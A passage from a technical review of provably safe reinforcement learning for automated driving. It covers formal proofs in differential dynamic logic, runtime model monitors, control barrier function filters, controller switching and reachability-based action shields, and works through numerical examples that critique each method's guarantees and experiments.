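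In normal traffic on the loop, SECRM-2D averaged 32.45 m/s, almost as fast as Gipps+Greedy at 32.51 m/s, and drove much more smoothly. On the freeway, it missed its route in 15% of overtaking drives at the closest spacing and 10% at the middle spacing, fewer than any other controller. At the closest spacing, raising the assumed reaction times of both the car and its follower from 0.1 s to 1 s lowered the car's average speed from 21.29 m/s to 19.21 m/s.

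The freeway tests tested the safety rule less severely than their names suggest. The other vehicles could not change lanes in the overtaking test, so none cut in. In the emergency test, they braked at only 3 m/s², far less than a car can manage on a dry road. Shi and colleagues do not state how many drives each percentage is based on.

### Two odd results

Gipps+Greedy follows other cars at the same maximal safe speed as SECRM-2D and checks its lane changes with similar rules. If those rules prevent crashes, Gipps+Greedy should not have crashed, but it did so 12% to 15% of the time in most freeway tests. Shi and colleagues do not explain these crashes. One possible cause is that all the comparison controllers used SUMO's own method for lane changes required by the route, which may have let Gipps+Greedy into gaps that its safety check would have rejected. This would fit the loop results, since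 Gipps+Greedy never crashed on the loop, which had no exits. It fits the freeway emergency test less well, because the car had no room to overtake, though it may still have tried to reach its exit.

A controller with nearly the same safety rule crashed often, so the freeway results are weak evidence for the rule until someone finds the cause of those crashes. A fairer comparison would apply SECRM-2D's lane-change check to every controller and record which condition was violated in each crash.

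The results for merging from a slip road are also odd. SECRM-2D had no crashes in this test and failed to merge in 13% of drives. But of the 16 figures for the other four controllers, 15 are identical to those from the overtaking test at the closest spacing, including average speeds to two decimal places. Only the exit planner's crash rate differs, at 11% instead of 18%. Such different tests could hardly produce the same numbers, so this is probably a copying error, and the merging comparison is unusable.

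### When the assumptions fail

The induction argument fails if the gap shrinks for a reason other than the leader's braking. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 m/s when a car at 20 m/s cuts in 20 m ahead. With maximum braking of 8 m/s², the ego car can satisfy the inequality only if the gap is at least 33.25 m. Below that, the rule requires harder braking than the car can deliver. The controller then sets a_cap to full braking, but Shi and colleagues' statement that the resulting action meets every constraint no longer holds.

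If the driver who cuts in holds 20 m/s, full braking by the ego car restores the safe gap within about 0.7 s. If that driver instead brakes at 8 m/s² immediately after cutting in and the ego car reacts after 0.1 s, the cars collide 1.9 s after the cut-in, with the ego car travelling about 11 m/s faster. The driver who cut in would be at fault under RSS, so the ego car's controller could still be called legally safe, but it could not be claimed never to crash.

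Misjudging how hard either car can brake can cause a crash even if no car cuts in. Suppose the gap is the original 36.25 m, but a wet road reduces the ego car's braking to 6 m/s² while the leader still brakes at 8 m/s². The ego car then hits the leader at about 14 m/s. If the leader instead brakes at 10 m/s² and the ego car at 8 m/s², the impact speed is about 7 m/s.

Close following leaves the least room for error. When both cars drive at 30 m/s with the 5 m gap that the rule allows, the ego car hits the leader if the leader brakes at more than about 8.3 m/s², only 4% above the assumed value. Shi and colleagues write that SECRM-2D avoids crashes "given accurate estimates" of the surrounding vehicles' reaction times and braking rates, but the controller cannot detect when an estimate is wrong.

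### Checking the model while driving

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, combined a proof with a check that reality still matches it. They wrote the proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. A safety statement has the form

init → [ (control ; motion)* ] safe

which means that a system starting in a state that satisfies "init" is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller selects an action and the system then moves according to its equations. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, checks each step of the proof. The logic also works for motion whose equations have no closed-form solution, according to *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024).

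Fulton and Platzer applied the method to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their model describes only the gap and the speed difference between two cars. The follower can open the gap with a relative acceleration A, close it with a relative acceleration B, or keep it constant if the speeds are equal. It may choose B only if it could still avoid a collision by switching to A one step later. In many states, several actions are provably safe, and the agent learns which of them earns the most reward.

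A method called ModelPlex derives two tests from the proved model, which run while the car drives. A controller monitor tests whether the proved controller could have selected the proposed action. A model monitor tests whether the last movement agreed with the equations. For instance, after t seconds at acceleration a, the speed must have changed by a × t. As long as the model monitor finds agreement, the agent may take only actions that pass the controller monitor. Fulton and Platzer prove that this restriction keeps the agent safe during learning if the model is accurate. Their guarantee for the finished policy also requires a fallback known to be safe.

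The two kinds of proof allow very different gaps. Suppose the ego car is closing at 10 m/s, with A = 8 m/s², B = 2 m/s² and steps of 0.1 s. Fulton and Platzer's model lets it keep closing until the gap is about 7.5 m, whereas the formula for a braking leader required 36.25 m. Their model assumes that the follower can always open the gap at 8 m/s², but if the leader also brakes at 8 m/s², the follower's full braking leaves the speed difference unchanged.

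The model monitor would detect the mistake one step later, because the closing speed should have dropped to 9.2 m/s but is still 10 m/s. By then the gap is 6.5 m, and the cars will collide whatever the follower does. A monitor can detect a wrong model only after a measurement contradicts it, so the model must still include any event that leaves no time to react.

Once the model monitor detects a mismatch, the agent may take any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that a wrong model may also be wrong about which actions are safe. But this removes the agent's protection when conditions become unfamiliar, so they also tried rewarding the agent for returning to states that the model describes.

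### Cruise control results

Fulton and Platzer tested the trained policies from 12,848 starting states in a simulator. After 100,000 training steps, ordinary RL crashed from 10,492 of them, while the monitored agent never crashed. But the monitored agent was safe mainly because it braked too much, and it fell too far behind the leader from 12,375 starting states. It followed steadily from the other 473, compared with 72 for ordinary RL.

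In another test, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars 2 units closer than the model allowed. The monitored agent then crashed from three to seven starting states, depending on how long it had trained, while ordinary RL crashed from more than 10,000. In a separate comparison with a 50% error rate, rewarding the agent for returning to modelled states reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

These results support the theorem in a simple, discretised task. The theorem's condition also matches the only entry in Wang and Althoff's table whose guarantee holds "if the model is accurate".

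### Several models at once

Because it is hard to ensure that a single model is accurate, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate, and it discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it. The theorem requires only that one of the original candidates is accurate.

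Suppose a car's brakes might deliver 60%, 80% or 100% of the 8 m/s² that the controller commands. From 30 m/s, the car would need about 94, 70 or 56 m to stop, so at first it must plan for 94 m. If a gentle command for 2 m/s² produces 1.6 m/s², the car can rule out the other two possibilities and plan for 70 m. An active version of the algorithm looks for safe actions that distinguish between the possibilities.

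This method works well for errors that show up in ordinary driving. A slippery road is harder to detect, because gentle braking may seem normal until the tyres reach their limit. Another driver's maximum braking is also hard to measure, because the ego car can usually observe it only in an emergency. The method also requires one of the candidate models to be correct. If the brakes deliver only 40%, the agent will eventually discard all three models and have no safety proof left.

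In a cruise control test, an unknown factor changed the effect of the car's acceleration in each episode. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while the 2018 method had 204. The researchers also used the approach for a car that had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian who might step onto a crossing.

### Successors since 2023

Later researchers applied the same tools to more realistic rules and software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X to prove the RSS rules for driving in one direction, and turns the proved model into Python code for simulation tests. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) presents a car-following model based on projected braking. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies differential dynamic logic and runtime monitors to the controller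 in Autoware, an open-source driving system, using a model of a vehicle that follows waypoints.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) present the most detailed successor for learned driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They model two cars in one highway lane. The other driver may choose any acceleration within the limits at any time, including full braking, which the 2018 model left out. The ego car observes the road at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its brakes may deliver more than a guaranteed minimum. If the ego car is behind and holds its speed, the safety condition reduces to the gap formula, with T as the reaction time, the ego car's minimum braking and the other car's maximum. Using KeYmaera X, they proved that if the ego car starts with enough room, the two cars never collide, for unlimited time and for all parameter values in the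 permitted ranges.

Prebet and colleagues then tested a trained network in 1,000 drives that started from states covered by the proof. In each drive, the car ahead made an emergency stop and the ego car had only its minimum braking. The network alone crashed in 996 drives. Hard braking had been rare in its training, and the ego car's brakes had always worked at full strength. There were no crashes when a monitor replaced the network's unverified actions with a fallback, or when a shield selected its most probable verified action.

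The proof was difficult to match to the simulator, whose default "brake" command only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate towards 15 m/s after a brake command. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained a new network that controlled the acceleration directly. The simulator still differed from the model, and a full model monitor would have switched off the shield in most states, so they used a weaker test that checked whether the proof covered the current state. The shield prevented crashes in these drives, but there was no full check that the cars moved as the proof assumes.

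The simulator could also be wrong, showing crashes that the proof rules out. In tests of a second network, Prebet and colleagues found 221 cases in which the car crashed even though it braked fully. They traced these crashes to the simulator's coarse time steps, and the crashes disappeared with finer ones.

The proof covers only one other car, either ahead or behind. If that car is behind and closing in fast, the ego car may have to accelerate to avoid being hit. A car with traffic both ahead and behind could therefore have to brake and accelerate at the same time. RSS avoids this conflict by making the following car responsible for the gap.

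## Control barrier functions and guarantees for one time step

The gap formula limits the speed of a car following another. On a motorway, a car also has to stay within lane boundaries, obey speed limits and avoid the vehicles beside and behind it. Control barrier functions (CBFs) let engineers write each of these requirements as a limit on acceleration and steering. A small optimisation then searches for an action that satisfies all of them.

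### From a safe gap to a limit on acceleration

A CBF is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative elsewhere. For car following, h can be the gap g minus the extra distance that the ego car needs to stop:

h = g − (v_E² − v_L²)/(2b)

where v_E and v_L are the speeds of the ego car and the leader, and both can brake at b. Suppose the ego car travels at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a leader at 20 m/s, and b is 8 m/s². The ego car needs 31.25 m more than the leader to stop, so h is 18.75 m.

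The controller limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

with γ above zero. The closer the car comes to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h after t seconds is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which never drops below zero.

The leader's behaviour also affects h, so the controller assumes the worst case, in which the leader brakes at b. The condition then becomes a limit on the ego car's acceleration a:

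a ≤ b(γh/v_E − 1)

With γ = 1 per second, the limit in the example is 8 × (18.75/30 − 1) = −3 m/s², so the car must brake at 3 m/s² or harder. With γ = 3, it may still accelerate at up to 7 m/s². A larger γ lets the car approach the edge of the safe set faster, so it brakes later and harder.

A safety filter applies such limits to the policy's proposed action u_RL by solving

minimise ½‖u − u_RL‖² subject to Au ≤ c

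where u contains the acceleration and the steering command, and each row of Au ≤ c is one barrier condition. This is action projection. With γ = 1, the filter changes a proposal to accelerate at 1 m/s² into braking at 3 m/s², but leaves a proposal to brake at 5 m/s² unchanged.

### When the protection lasts

The theory guarantees safety for unlimited time if h is valid, the model of the vehicles is correct, and the filter always has an allowed action. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) distinguishes a valid CBF from a candidate CBF, which only describes the safe states. With a valid CBF, there is an action in every safe state that satisfies the condition and is within the vehicle's limits. The function above is valid for a single lane because full braking satisfies the condition even at h = 0.

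A simpler candidate might require a gap of at least 5 m, so that h = g − 5. Acceleration changes the gap only through the speed, so it does not appear in dh/dt, and the designer has to apply the condition twice. The first application limits the closing speed to γ(g − 5). With γ = 1, a car closing at 10 m/s reaches this limit at a gap of 15 m. To stay within the limit, it must then brake at 10 m/s² if the leader holds its speed, and at 18 m/s² if the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The car can brake at only 8 m/s², so the filter has no allowed action. This candidate would also accept the car that is 50 m from a stopped obstacle and can no longer avoid it.

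Control barrier functions that are each valid on their own can conflict when a filter combines them. For example, braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. At h = 0, the car needs to brake fully in a straight line, which uses all the grip. If it is also drifting towards the edge of its lane, it needs to steer back, so it can satisfy either condition but not both.

Xu and colleagues write that no general method produces a valid CBF for vehicles with limited acceleration and steering, so engineers often use candidate functions without the safety guarantee. They mention a published shield for connected vehicles that makes an emergency stop when the optimisation has no solution. Its guarantee holds only if a solution always exists, and there is no proof that the emergency stop is safe.

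### Learning the model's error while driving

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, describe their algorithm as the first to combine CBFs with model-free RL. It starts with a rough model of the vehicle and learns the model's error from data. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate together with its uncertainty, provides a range for the error. The filter then requires

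h(next step) ≥ (1 − η)h(now) − ε

for the worst error in that range. The number η, between 0 and 1, plays the role of γ. The slack ε lets the filter break the condition when no action satisfies it, at a very high penalty.

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the filter never needs slack, the car stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, the confidence level of the range. If the filter needs slack of up to ε, h can fall as low as −ε/η. For example, if h is the gap minus a required 2 m and η is 0.1, slack of 0.1 m could shrink the gap to 1 m, and slack of 0.25 m could allow a collision.

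The stated probability is hard to apply to a whole drive, as with the per-decision limits at intersections. With a 95% range and independent errors, the chance that the range is correct at every one of 100 steps is below 1%, although a single miss does not necessarily cause a violation.

In the driving test, the algorithm controlled the fourth of five simulated cars on a straight road and tried to save fuel. It received the position, speed and acceleration of every other car by radio, but its model of its own car ignored drag, and its models of the neighbouring drivers were inaccurate. With the filter, the car always kept the required 2 m gap during training, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good policy but still stayed safe with the filter, so safety in this test did not depend on successful learning.

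Cheng and colleagues assume that someone supplies a valid safe set and acknowledge that computing one is difficult. Without a valid set, the car may reach a state from which it cannot stay safe.

### Wang's highway planner

In *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, Wang (2022) set out to define such sets for general motorway driving. The policy selects an acceleration and a turning rate every 0.04 s, and the filter corrects them.

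Wang uses the function h from the car-following example for the vehicle ahead, assuming no reaction time and equal braking for both vehicles. A mirrored function protects the gap to the vehicle behind. The car must stay in its lane unless the gaps in the next lane are large enough for a lane change, in which case it only has to stay on the road. Further conditions enforce the speed limit, forbid reversing and prevent braking and steering from exceeding the tyres' grip.

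The filter assumes that vehicles ahead brake as hard as they can, but sideways motion has no such simple worst case. For a vehicle that merges illegally, Wang assumes a maximum heading angle and no acceleration, and writes that "this bound is not formally correct". Wang argues that the method still ensures legal safety, because the bound applies only to vehicles that break the law.

**Relaxing the conditions.** An illegal cut-in can leave the filter without an allowed action. The filter first weakens the condition for the vehicle behind, so that it only prevents contact. It then reduces γ for the conditions that the car already violates. Outside the safe set, γ is normally 1/0.04 = 25, which requires the car to return within one step. The relaxed optimisation minimises

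½‖u − u_RL‖² + ½(25 − γ)²

so it returns the car to the safe set as fast as it can without changing the policy's action too much.

If a cut-in leaves h at −10 m and γ = 25, h would have to rise at 250 m/s, which is impossible. If the leader brakes fully, as the filter assumes, full braking by the ego car only stops h from falling. The filter therefore has to reduce γ to zero and brake fully, and h recovers only if the leader brakes less hard than assumed. Wang reports that in the experiments the optimisation failed only because of conditions that the car had already violated, but does not prove that this always holds.

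Wang turned the highD recordings of German motorways into 3,000 scenarios of 40 s each and used 70% of them for training. In each, the learning car replaced a recorded vehicle and had to reach that vehicle's final position. It earned 1,000 points for arriving and lost 1,000 for a collision or for leaving the road. With the filter, the car had no accidents during training. Without it, about 5% of drives still ended in a collision after learning had stabilized.

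A third agent also lost points whenever the filter corrected its action. The table shows the results for the remaining highD scenarios and for the SUMO simulator, where other vehicles react to the car. Each cell gives the rates of collisions, road departures and arrivals.

| Agent | highD | SUMO |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.07% / 0.70% / 83.36% | 0.89% / 0.04% / 88.01% |
| Filter | 0% / 0% / 93.22% | 0% / 0% / 68.78% |
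| Filter and correction penalty | 0% / 0% / 88.11% | 0% / 0% / 82.42% |
| Filter, switched off for the test | 29.27% / 18.85% / 47.74% | 4.49% / 34.16% / 35.33% |
| Filter and penalty, filter switched off for the test | 4.33% / 0.34% / 89.95% | 0.77% / 0.07% / 81.75% |

The filter prevented every accident in these tests. Wang also writes that the protected agent reaches its goal as often as the unprotected one, which is true for the recorded traffic. In SUMO, however, the share of arrivals fell from 88% to 69%, or to 82% with the correction penalty.

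### Why the guarantee covers one step

Wang claims that the planner ensures legal safety for unlimited time because its conditions for the vehicles ahead and behind come from invariably safe sets. But Wang and Althoff later listed the same planner as having a guarantee for one time step.

The paper describes two limits. The optimisation treats the car's state as constant, which is reasonable only within a single step. The worst case also covers other vehicles braking in their own lanes, but not legally changing lanes. In the paper's example, this forecast still keeps the ego car safe 0.4 s ahead, but after 1 s another vehicle has moved into the ego car's lane. Set-based prediction includes that move because it computes every position that other vehicles could legally reach.

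The later classification is right for the planner as a whole. Wang does not prove that all the conditions together always leave an allowed action, and they might not, because braking and steering can conflict. In a single lane, the barrier for the vehicle ahead supports a claim beyond one time step, since full braking always satisfies it.

Wang and Althoff also tested the older filter with random actions at planning horizons of 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 s. They counted a run as unsafe if the car caused a collision or left the road. The older filter's share of unsafe runs rose with the horizon, while their own method, which uses set-based prediction, had no unsafe runs at any horizon. They show the older filter's rates only in a bar chart.

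Wang is an author of both methods, and the test uses the older one in a way it was not designed for. The original filter solves for one step, then starts again with new measurements. For longer horizons, Wang and Althoff predicted the later states with the vehicle model and solved for several steps together. The results therefore support their argument that the lane-based forecast becomes unreliable over longer horizons, but they do not show that the original filter becomes less safe over a longer drive.

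The longer horizon still matters in practice because a car needs time to process its measurements and compute a plan. At 30 m/s, it travels 1.2 m in 0.04 s but 12 m in 0.4 s, the interval at which Wang and Althoff's planner computes a new trajectory.

### Switching to a safe controller

Wang and Althoff list one other controller with a guarantee for one time step, Simplex-Drive, from *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021). It switches between two controllers instead of correcting single actions. A learned policy normally drives, and a baseline controller takes over when a monitor detects that safety conditions require it. The baseline selects a velocity outside the velocity obstacles, which are the sets of velocities that would lead the car into another vehicle. Chen and colleagues formally prove that the system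 is correct, and it always stayed safe in simulated lane changes in dense traffic.

According to Wang and Althoff, Simplex-Drive predicts which velocities other vehicles can reach, given limits on their acceleration and steering angle. Over a single step, this range is narrow. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² can slow only to 24.2 m/s in 0.1 s, but it can slow to 9 m/s in 2 s. The automated vehicle may therefore choose a velocity that avoids a collision at every speed the other vehicle can reach in 0.1 s, but causes one at a speed it can reach in 2 s.

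The timing of the switch is also critical. A common rule lets an untrusted controller continue as long as its predicted path stays safe for a fixed time. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, show with counterexamples that this rule can hand over too late, as the 2 s check did for the car 50 m from an obstacle. The switch has to happen while the system is still in a recoverable set, from which the backup controller can keep it safe. Switching then is safe but can be cautious, since it may stop the untrusted controller when it would have caused no harm.

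### Barrier functions used only in training

Some recent methods use barrier functions to train the policy, then let it drive without a filter. This saves computation, but the guarantee ends without the filter. In Wang's results on highD with the filter off, the agent trained with the filter but without the correction penalty crashed nearly ten times as often as the agent that had never had one. The filter had kept it out of dangerous situations, so it had not learned to handle them.

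Robot tests of *CBF-RL* show a similar effect. A policy trained only with the filter did well while the filter ran and much worse without it. Adding a reward based on the barrier conditions solved most of the problem, and the resulting policy could reach its goals without a filter, though its safety was only shown empirically.

In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) calculate how much each action violates the barrier conditions and turn the result into a penalty between 0 and 1, instead of filtering the actions. They tested this with several connected vehicles at a simulated intersection, at model scale, with a top speed of 1 m/s. The score increased by one point for each vehicle that reached its exit, and decreased by one for each collision and by a small amount for harsh driving.

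Averaged over all tested settings, the policies with the barrier penalty scored 7.2, compared with −2.8 for those with penalties for short distances and −2.3 for those with penalties for a short time to collision. Much of this difference arose because the other penalties were harder to tune. With the best settings, the scores were 8.5, 4.5 and 7.7 respectively, so the barrier penalty was only slightly better than the time-to-collision penalty. Xu and Alrifaee do not report collisions separately or claim a guarantee for the trained policy.

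### Filters that stay on

A filter that runs while the car drives can keep a safety guarantee only if it always has an allowed action. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) presents a filter that keeps a vehicle within road boundaries of any shape. An undertrained policy had between 7.0 and 28.6 collisions per 30 s run without the filter, depending on the scenario, and none in any of the 20 runs with it. Those 20 runs total ten minutes of driving, and the filter handles only a single vehicle.

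*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has "safety guarantees" in its title. A large language model, trained further with RL, decides whether the car changes lanes on a simulated highway. A planner then looks several steps ahead and applies barrier conditions at each step, with slack so that it finds a solution more often. If the slack only lets the barrier function h fall faster, h can still stay above zero, but slack on the safety limit itself allows violations.

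The general planning problem that Shu and colleagues describe does not require a plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe. Finding one plan therefore does not ensure that the car can find the next. They report a 100% success rate in tests in light traffic, which does not guarantee success in other conditions.

Xu and colleagues solve the problem of missing solutions for connected vehicles with their Backup-Horizon CBF. At each step, the filter simulates every vehicle braking to a stop along its route. h is the smallest safety margin in that simulation, calculated from the exact outlines of the vehicles and the road. If the margin is the gap between the cars, h in the car-following example is again 18.75 m, the distance between them once both have stopped. The simulation also works at a roundabout or an intersection, where no simple formula exists.

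The filter has already checked a simulation in which all vehicles brake. If they brake for one step, the rest of their braking follows that simulation, so the smallest margin cannot shrink. The filter can therefore allow braking at every step, and it can choose a milder action when there is room. Each vehicle calculates its own action after receiving the others' states and routes. For each pair of vehicles, the filter splits the safety condition into two parts, so both can act at the same time without making the pair unsafe.

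In simulations on maps of a real roundabout and a real intersection, the filter prevented all collisions and its guarantee held at every step. The filters that Xu and colleagues compared it with allowed collisions, lost their guarantee or used full braking far more often. In a test based on recorded roundabout traffic with 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the protected policies had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'.

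The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies to the vehicle model at the moments when the controller acts. Collisions must be avoidable when the drive starts, and any vehicle that arrives later must leave the others a way to avoid a collision. Most importantly, every vehicle must cooperate and share its state and route without delay. The proof does not cover a human driver who enters the roundabout without sending a route, because the simulated braking assumes that every vehicle follows a known path and can be made to stop.

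## Reachability checks that cover the planning horizon

Xu and colleagues' filter can simulate a single braking path for each vehicle because all the vehicles share their routes. A car driving among humans doesn't have their routes, so it has to allow for every path they might take. Reachability analysis does this by calculating with sets of possible positions and speeds. If the regions that the car and another vehicle could occupy never overlap, the two cannot collide during the period the calculation covers.

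### Computing a reachable set

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, define the reachable set at time t as

R(t) = { ξ(t, x₀, u, w) : x₀ ∈ X₀, w(τ) ∈ W for all τ from 0 to t }

Here ξ is the solution of the car's equations of motion, X₀ is the set of possible starting states, u is the control input, and W is the set of possible disturbances, including errors in the model.

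Suppose a car is holding a speed of 20 m/s. Its measured position may be wrong by 0.1 m and its measured speed by 0.1 m/s, and disturbances may change its acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s². After 1 s, the car could be anywhere from 19.7 to 20.3 m ahead of its measured starting position. After 2 s, the range has widened to 39.3–40.7 m. The program then adds the car's length and width, in every orientation the car could have, to get the area it might occupy.

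The program divides the planning horizon into short intervals and computes a reachable set that covers the whole of each interval. Checking only single moments could miss a collision. At 30 m/s, a car travels 12 m in 0.4 s, so it could be entirely short of a stationary car at one check and entirely past it at the next, 0.4 s later.

No general method computes the exact reachable set of a car that steers, because its equations of motion are nonlinear. The program instead computes a larger set that encloses the exact one. Kochdumper and colleagues' algorithm replaces the equations with a polynomial and treats the largest error this could cause as an additional disturbance. If the enclosure does not touch an obstacle, the exact set cannot either, so the overestimate cannot make the car unsafe. It can make the car too cautious, because the check rejects any action whose enclosure touches an obstacle,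 even if the car would have been safe. Shorter time steps give a tighter enclosure but take longer to compute.

### Predicting where other road users could go

Set-based prediction applies the same idea to other road users. Because another driver's future actions are unknown, the program treats every permitted action as possible. Wang and Althoff combine three limits on what a vehicle can do.

The first limits acceleration to 11.5 m/s² in any direction. After t seconds, the vehicle must be within ½ × 11.5 × t² metres of the point it would have reached at constant velocity. That is 0.9 m after 0.4 s, 3.7 m after 0.8 s and 23 m after 2 s. A circle with a radius of 23 m covers every lane of a motorway, so this limit alone would leave almost no free space for the autonomous car.

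The lane-following limit assumes that the vehicle stays in lanes it may use, does not reverse, has limited engine power and respects the speed limit, with an allowance for mild speeding. These assumptions remove most of the sideways part of the circle.

The last limit is the duty to keep a safe distance. Suppose another vehicle is 20 m behind the car at the same speed. If only the acceleration limit applied, that vehicle could close the gap in 1.9 s, so even a plan to hold speed for 2 s would fail the check. Traffic rules forbid this, so the program removes the positions that would put the other vehicle too close to the car.

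The predicted area at each time is

O = O_acc ∩ O_lane ∩ (everything outside O_safe)

where O_acc and O_lane are the areas permitted by the first two limits, and O_safe is the area the vehicle must keep clear. A driver who respects all three limits is always somewhere in O, so the prediction still covers every lawful movement.

The prediction can be wrong about a driver who breaks the rules. When Wang and Althoff's program detects a violation, it changes or drops the corresponding limit. The prediction then covers the driver's new behaviour, but it did not cover the violation itself, so the correction may come too late, as with Fulton and Platzer's model monitor.

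The computing time grows in proportion to the number of road users and prediction intervals. In Wang and Althoff's motorway tests, the prediction took 185 ms on average and was the slowest part of the safety layer.

### Finding the closest safe action

A simple shield would compute a reachable set for the policy's proposed action, reject the action if the set touched an obstacle, and try another. Kochdumper and colleagues instead compute one reachable set for all available actions, in a form that records which action leads to which states. They do this by treating the control input as part of the car's state. The result has the form

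x = p(α) + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …

where x is a state the car could reach and p is a polynomial. The numbers α, each between −1 and 1, describe the action. The numbers β, also between −1 and 1, scale the vectors g and represent everything the car cannot choose, such as disturbances and approximation errors. Choosing an action fixes α, and the remaining uncertainty forms a small set around p(α).

The shield can now turn each obstacle into a limit on the action. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and another vehicle might occupy the lane from 15.2 m ahead after 0.8 s. With a constant acceleration a, the car travels 16 + 0.32a metres in that time, with an uncertainty of 0.2 m. To stay behind the other vehicle, it needs

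16 + 0.32a + 0.2 ≤ 15.2

so it must brake at about 3.1 m/s² or harder. If the policy proposes holding the speed, braking at 3.1 m/s² is the closest safe action in that lane.

The car might also avoid the other vehicle by passing on the left. The shield represents each obstacle as a polygon and requires the car to be entirely beyond at least one of its sides. It then solves

minimise ‖α − α_RL‖² subject to this condition for every obstacle and time interval

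where α_RL describes the policy's proposal. The optimisation includes yes-or-no variables that select a side of each obstacle, because staying behind and passing are separate options with unsafe actions in between.

Kochdumper and colleagues prove that an action satisfying these conditions keeps the car out of every unsafe area for all disturbances in W. This gives a hard guarantee against collisions over the planning horizon, provided that the vehicle model and measurement limits are correct and other road users obey the traffic rules assumed in the prediction.

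Unlike the basic method, the driving version allows two successive control inputs within a plan, because a single constant input would often leave no safe option. It also uses a feedback controller to correct deviations from the planned path, which keeps the reachable sets small. To save time, it uses 60 reachable sets computed in advance and simplifies the optimisation to a linear problem. Every action the simplified version accepts is still safe, but it may not be the closest safe action.

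The shield can also fail to find a safe action when one exists, because the enclosures are larger than the exact sets and the chosen form of control excludes some manoeuvres.

### Results on 2,000 traffic scenarios

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the shield on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of motion-planning problems. The car had the dimensions of a BMW 320i, planned 0.8 s ahead and replanned every 0.4 s. The policy had trained without the shield. The last row of the table shows a version that merges similar limits to save time.

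| Controller | Collisions | Goals reached | Average optimisation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) | – |
| Policy with shield | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) | 43 ms |
| Policy with shield and merged limits | 0 | 1,924 (96.20%) | 35 ms |

In one of the ten collisions, the unshielded car changed lanes too early and hit a truck. With the shield, it changed lanes a little later and reached its goal.

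The car reached 18 more goals with the shield than without it, although a common worry about safety layers is that they make a car worse at reaching its goals. The shield prevented only ten collisions, so in at least eight scenarios the unshielded car failed in some other way and the shielded car succeeded. The paper does not explain these cases.

The test is weaker evidence about collisions, because the policy crashed only ten times without the shield. Even if the true collision rate with the shield were one in 1,000 scenarios, there would be a 13.5% chance of seeing none in 2,000. The proof is therefore the main evidence for the shield.

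The driving study also does not show how a policy learns with the shield active. The only evidence comes from a simulated quadrotor whose target path ran partly through a forbidden area. An agent trained with the shield learned the task in 400,000 steps and never entered the forbidden area, while an agent trained with a penalty took 2 million steps and still entered it after training.

### A small car on a real track

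The same researchers ran the shield on an F1tenth car, a 51 cm long model racing car. A laser scanner measured the surroundings, and the program enclosed the measured points in polygons. The car drove at up to 0.5 m/s and planned 2 s ahead. Each optimisation took an average of 0.14 s on the car's own computer.

The policy was trained on four simulated maps that resembled the real track. The car drove into an obstacle without the shield, but went around it and reached the goal when the shield was on. This demonstrates that the method can run on real hardware, but the car moved slower than walking pace and the paper shows no moving traffic.

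Kochdumper and colleagues also used the experiment to check conformance. They recorded the real car's movements and chose limits for the disturbances and measurement errors so that the model covered the recordings. Recordings cannot rule out a larger error on a different surface or with a worn tyre, so their claim that this ensures the model encloses all possible behaviours of the car is too strong.

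Kochdumper and colleagues also describe how to include computing time in the proof. The program reserves a fixed computing time, predicts every state the car could be in when that time ends, and plans from that whole set. If the computation takes too long, the car continues with its previous safe plan or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

### What happens when the horizon ends

The shield guarantees safety only for the 0.8 s that each plan lasts. If the car finds no new safe plan after 0.4 s, it can follow the second half of the old one, but the proof does not cover what happens after that plan ends. Braking at 8 m/s² for the remaining 0.4 s reduces the car's speed by only 3.2 m/s.

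Replanning does not solve this problem, as shown by the car that passed a 2 s check and still hit an obstacle. The same can happen behind a moving vehicle. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 10 m behind a leader at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s². If both brake fully, the gap shrinks by 10 m every second. After 0.8 s, 2 m remain, so the plan passes a 0.8 s check, but the cars collide 0.2 s later.

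Kochdumper and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is a fail-safe planner that takes over when the shield finds no safe plan. This works only if a safe plan still exists at that moment, and in the example none does. Miller and colleagues' counterexamples to late switching show the same problem.

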